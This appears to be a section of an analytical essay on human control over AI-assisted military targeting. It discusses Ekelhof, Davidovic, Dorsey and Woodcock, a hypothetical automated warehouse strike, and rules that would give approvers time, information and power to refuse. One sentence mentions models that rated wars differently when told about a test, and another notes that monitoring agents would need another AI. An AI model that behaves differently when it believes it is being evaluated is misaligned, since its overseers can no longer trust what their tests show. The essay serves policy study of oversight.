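| Article 36's meaningful human control | Each individual attack | Earlier choices, such as function codes and casualty tables |
| UN experts' text | Weapons that identify, select and engage without a person | Software that proposes targets to a person |
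| US–Chinese understanding, as Bessent described it | Every military decision made with AI | What the person must know or be able to do |
| Anthropic's exclusion | Weapons that fire with nobody in the loop | Suggesting and ranking targets, planning strikes |
| Kelly's amendment | Authority to use lethal force | The work that determines what the authority sees |

### The pilot above the clouds

In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof thinks the debate concentrates on the wrong moment. Ekelhof spoke with more than fifty people who work on targeting and sat in on courses, exercises and war games. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Ekelhof goes through a routine air strike to show how little the person at the trigger may decide.

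An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a night of thick cloud and heavy rain. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already vetted and validated the target. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, a weapons recommendation, and an estimate that the risk to civilians is low provided the planners' restrictions apply. Because the estimated risk is low, the pilot may not have to ask for permission on the way. The pilot typically doesn't see the compound. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the satellite-guided bombs, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot doesn't gather intelligence or analyse the law, and on unplanned missions sometimes doesn't know what kind of target is being attacked.

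For Article 36, a person who presses "fire" on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness" has no real control. One can answer that the briefing gave the pilot that awareness, since the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target. Ekelhof sets out both readings but rejects the question of whether the pilot has control, because the people who set objectives, develop targets, estimate casualties and weigh proportionality share control of the strike. Ekelhof would ask instead whether the military organisation as a whole keeps control over the critical decisions. Intelligence staff do perhaps 85 to 90 percent of targeting, and targets are selected in meetings held before anyone has chosen a weapon. Ekelhof would therefore discuss autonomous targeting instead of autonomous weapons.

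This fits the strikes in earlier sections better than any of the official formulas does. The building code, the casualty tables and the skipped database warning all came before anyone pulled the trigger, so a rule about pulling the trigger would not have changed them.

When control is distributed, though, everyone can assume somebody else has exercised it. The Dutch officers at Hawija trusted the American intelligence, and the pilot trusted the officers. Ekelhof quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staff absorbed in the daily routine can slide into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy". Saying that control lies in the process identifies where to look for it, but someone still has to check the steps and may find that nobody was deciding anything at one of them.

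### Evidence that a program has chosen

If people exercise most of their control early in the targeting process, that is where AI displaces the most control. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) makes this argument about agents that combine drone video, intercepted calls and reports into one picture for a commander. An agent is a program in which a language model plans its own steps, uses other software, checks the results and continues until it reaches a goal. There is no public evidence that existing products such as Anduril's Lattice have a language model at their centre. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 foresees agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and the Defense Innovation Unit offered a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct groups of vehicles in plain language.

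Suppose a commander tells such an agent that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks which one. Older software could do this only if somebody had programmed the goal in advance. The agent breaks the request into smaller tasks, sends a drone for a closer look, decides which of two conflicting sensor readings to rely on, and recalls that trees distorted the colours last time. It also decides when the evidence is good enough to stop and whether to consult a person. Davidovic argues that these are judgments, and that the features that make agents useful also take these judgments away from people.

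Under the modest minimum for human control that Davidovic proposes, human judgment must be part of the ordinary explanation of why forces struck one target and not another. A human's final approval does not meet this minimum if the agent chose the evidence. Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer reported that the man owned the right kind of gun but left out the video proving his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but we would look at the officer's omission to understand the mistake.

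The comparison is a good one, and it also describes strikes without any AI. In Uruzgan the analysts' report of children never reached the ground team. In 2003 President Bush approved strikes based on briefings from the command that wanted them. Commanders have always reasoned from evidence that someone else picked. If Davidovic is right, the difference is that a person picked it, exercised judgment in doing so, and could answer for it. An AI agent that picks the evidence leaves a gap in the chain where Ekelhof would expect to find human control.

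Davidovic considers several replies. Developers and testers exercise judgment before anyone uses the agent, but their intentions are too remote from a particular strike to explain it, especially once the agent has set its own intermediate goals and drawn on its own memory. People could monitor the agent, but it handles so much data that they would need another AI to do so, and they would then be judging that AI's performance rather than the target.

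I find the second reply convincing for continuous monitoring but much less so for checks on single targets. An analyst who compares the agent's proposed building with a fresh image is judging the most important fact, however the agent chose the building. The cadets at West Point could resist wrong advice because they could see the aircraft themselves. Davidovic's conclusion therefore holds where the approver has only the agent's selection, but is weaker where the approver also has access to the raw material and time to examine it.

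Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic and recommends relying less on human judgment as a safeguard. In this view, requiring people to sign off when they cannot judge effectively is "window dressing" that distracts from better testing and from fixed limits that are not left to a language model to interpret. But this alternative depends on measuring errors, which the Pentagon declined to do for its casualty estimates.

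### Counting since Vietnam

Jessica Dorsey sees the AI tools in Gaza as the next step in a trend that she traces back to Vietnam. There, the US military's Hamlet Evaluation System scored villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control. The inputs were subjective, people manipulated the data, and the scores missed what was happening on the ground. Critics named this error, ignoring whatever cannot be counted, after Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time. Dorsey follows the same habit through the networked warfare of the 1990s and the drone strikes on people whose movements matched a pattern, and on to the casualty threshold.

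Dorsey claims that numbers affect legal reasoning, partly through anchoring, the pull that a first figure exerts on later judgments. A commander who has seen an estimate of 3 may keep relying on it after a report that more families have arrived. A limit can also act as an anchor, making 12 expected deaths look restrained when 20 are permitted. Dorsey also expects that officers who follow recommendations for long enough will lose the ability to work without them, and cites a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after using AI support.

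The case of the soldier who thought any number under 10 meant he could shoot supports this. But the 2003 planners reworked hundreds of attacks because of a numerical limit, and the duty of precautions requires reworking attacks to spare civilians. Numbers seem to do most damage when people take them as permission to stop thinking, and some good when they make people look again. AI could strengthen either effect, depending on how a command uses it.

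Taylor Woodcock, another legal scholar, starts from the distinction between rules and standards. Anyone with a speed reading can apply a rule such as a speed limit, but proportionality is a standard, and applying it requires discretion in the circumstances. Woodcock distinguishes software that supplies information from software that recommends a decision, and argues that recommendations on proportionality are not fit for purpose. A machine-learning system derives its output from patterns in past data, while the law requires somebody to weigh competing values in the case at hand. Software that only informs is less objectionable, though its errors, biases and opacity still shape its users' reasoning.

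Woodcock's contrast with pattern-matching, written soon after ChatGPT appeared, is less convincing in 2026, when a language model can write a legal argument about a particular warehouse that many officers would accept. That argument may not reflect what produced the recommendation, and the models that rated wars differently when told about a test give reason to doubt that it does. The legal duty to refrain from excessive attacks still falls on the people who plan or decide on them.

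The distinction between informing and recommending is also hard to maintain in a targeting cell. "5 Low" is formally information about an estimate and a threshold, but for an officer whose authority ends at "5 Low", it works as a recommendation to go ahead. It would be more practical to distinguish recommendations to strike from recommendations not to. A mistaken go-ahead can kill the people in the next building, while a mistaken warning usually causes a delay, so Woodcock's objection applies most strongly to software that recommends striking.

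### Consistency and results

Defenders of procedure can accept much of this and still prefer procedure to unaided judgment. Roorda argues that steps like NATO's keep autonomous weapons under human control, and concludes that states could lawfully use such weapons in many situations. Staff who follow fixed steps also treat similar targets alike and leave folders, votes and estimates that an investigator can read afterwards, while the commander who falls silent and then decides leaves no comparable record.

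Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* argues that the standard of meaningful human control duplicates existing law. One commonly proposed element is that combatants must obtain information about the location, the target and the weapon's effects before an attack, which the law of war already requires.

Both points are right, but a review can only examine what the procedure made people write down, and at Hawija the procedure had no place to record the explosives. The existing duty to verify targets is also sound, but it does not specify whether the approver should have eight minutes or eight hours to do it. A more specific rule about human control could set the conditions a person needs to comply with the law, without changing the law's content.

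Another objection is that victims do not care who decided. If software misidentifies fewer people than soldiers do, requiring a human decision leads to more deaths, and Larry Lewis's figures on misidentification in Afghanistan show how much room for improvement there is. Ramos (2026), who served in a US Army Ranger platoon that fought for 27 hours in the mountains of Khowst in 2009, draws the opposite lesson from a similar failure. *We Shot the Wrong People* argues for human judgment, though its title acknowledges how badly that judgment can fail.

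The argument from results is strong for steps that have a right answer, such as determining whether a car carries explosives, provided somebody counts the errors in combat, not just on a test range. It does not work for proportionality, because experts disagree on what would count as an error. Davidovic also finds purposes other than safety behind demands for human judgment, including having someone responsible and respecting the dignity of the people under attack, and a lower error rate serves neither of these.

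### A strike that complies with almost everything

In this version of the warehouse example, software is used at every step. A program recognises the repair shop in satellite images. An agent gathers reports, drops those it considers unreliable and writes the target folder. Another program confirms that the folder is complete and that repair shops are on the list of approved target types. A search for protected places finds none because the data sets don't include the school that opened last year in the building behind the warehouse. The casualty estimate is 0. Under the invented approval matrix, a planned strike on a military target with an estimate of 0 goes to a brigade commander.

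The commander has sixty strikes to clear in an eight-hour shift, which allows eight minutes for each. The screen shows an image, the finding that the target is valid, and an estimate with no civilian harm to weigh against the advantage. The reports that the agent dropped are not on the screen, and nothing on it gives a reason to refuse. Any competent officer would approve the strike on this information, so the approval is computation rather than judgment.

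A person selected the target and a crew will release the bomb, so the strike has a human in the loop and involves no autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. The UN experts' text does not apply, for the same reason. The strike also fits what Bessent said the two presidents had agreed, since a human was involved. Anthropic's exclusion would not have prevented the agent from running on Claude, because authority over lethal force remained with a human, who would also face the inquiry afterwards. Article 36's demand for awareness is the only one the strike might not meet, and only if awareness includes knowing what the programs had not searched.

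Ekelhof's pilot decided as little as this commander. But intelligence officers, lawyers and a commander had each considered that particular compound before the pilot took off, and any of them could have asked about the basis for striking it. In the automated version, people wrote the list of approved targets, chose the data sets and tested the agent, but none of them considered this warehouse. Checking only whether somebody pressed the button would not distinguish the two strikes.

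A real brigade commander can always phone to ask about a strike, and some would, so one could object that the case is unfair. But an officer who phones about all sixty strikes in a shift will not get through the queue, and an officer who phones about only one needs a reason to choose it over the other fifty-nine.

### Rules that name the step

The commander lacked a question that was still open, enough time, information the programs had not already filtered, and a practical way to say no. Proposals for human control differ in which of these they would provide. Some of the most specific provisions are in old military procedures that do not mention AI.

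| Arrangement or proposal | Step | Time | Information | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US target vetting, 2016 | Is the folder's description correct? | Normally ten working days for about twenty targets | Nine listed items, including sources | Agencies can disagree, but the commander may go ahead or skip vetting |
| Dutch red card holder, 2015 | The whole strike | Not fixed | Part of the intelligence | Complete |
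| Article 36 | Each attack | Not fixed | Awareness of what one is attacking | Implied |
| Dorsey | Precautions and proportionality | Slower for high-stakes decisions | Other intelligence and context beside the software's output | Built-in pauses to challenge it |
| Davidovic | Any step close enough to explain the outcome | Not fixed | Depends on the purpose of the control | Fixed limits in software, beside human refusal |
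| UN experts' text | Use of an autonomous weapon | Not fixed | "Context-appropriate" | Not fixed |

Both military arrangements fail. The vetting agencies had time and information but could not stop a strike, while the red card holder could stop any strike but had little to base a refusal on. Having one of the four does not make up for lacking another, which is a reason to distrust any rule that provides for control only in general terms.

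Dorsey's proposal comes closest to covering all the steps. Targeting staff would mark the points where someone must make a legal decision, and designers would keep pauses there that they might otherwise remove for speed. Staff would also compare expected with actual harm after strikes, and commanders would train on past cases instead of numerical limits. Dorsey gives less detail on who may refuse and what happens to them afterwards. Davidovic adds that the distance between a person's judgment and the strike needs a limit, which should depend on whether we want the person there for safety, responsibility or something else. A person there for safety should be where errors are easiest to see, which may be far from the strike.

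The burden of such rules is mostly time. In an invented example, a commander needs 5 minutes to compare the building and its neighbours with a recent image, 10 to read the evidence against the target and 10 to hear the lawyer. At 25 minutes each, a commander could review 19 strikes in an eight-hour shift. Clearing 60 would take 25 hours, or slightly more than three shifts. An army might reasonably refuse to spend this long on incoming missiles. For planned strikes on targets such as warehouses, the rules would require a few more officers or fewer strikes.

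Some of the time needed has to be found before the war. Ekelhof notes that analysing a country's oil refineries or air defences as a system can take many months. She adds that NATO's formal process begins only after member governments have decided to intervene, and that preparing earlier is politically awkward. Forces may then run out of prepared targets in the first weeks and strike whatever turns up. Software that helps analysts prepare could increase human control here, as Ekelhof allows, provided the command uses the saved hours to check targets rather than to list more of them.

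Rules can easily give reviewers the power to refuse a target, but it is hard to verify that reviewers can use it in practice. If a careful reviewer would turn down one proposal in twenty, the chance that sixty in a row all deserve approval is about 5 percent (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so a shift of sixty proposals without a refusal would justify a closer look. Commands could also include deliberately flawed targets in exercises to see which reviewers catch them, as airports test screeners by projecting images of weapons into baggage scanners.

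A treaty could hardly set a required number of minutes per strike, and no government will let foreign inspectors into its strike cells. A treaty could require states to record how long approvers took, what they opened and how often they refused, so that each state's own investigators and courts can see the records. Even this would go beyond the interpretation Turkey formally stated in September, and it would require the drafters in Geneva to write about targeting software as well as weapons.
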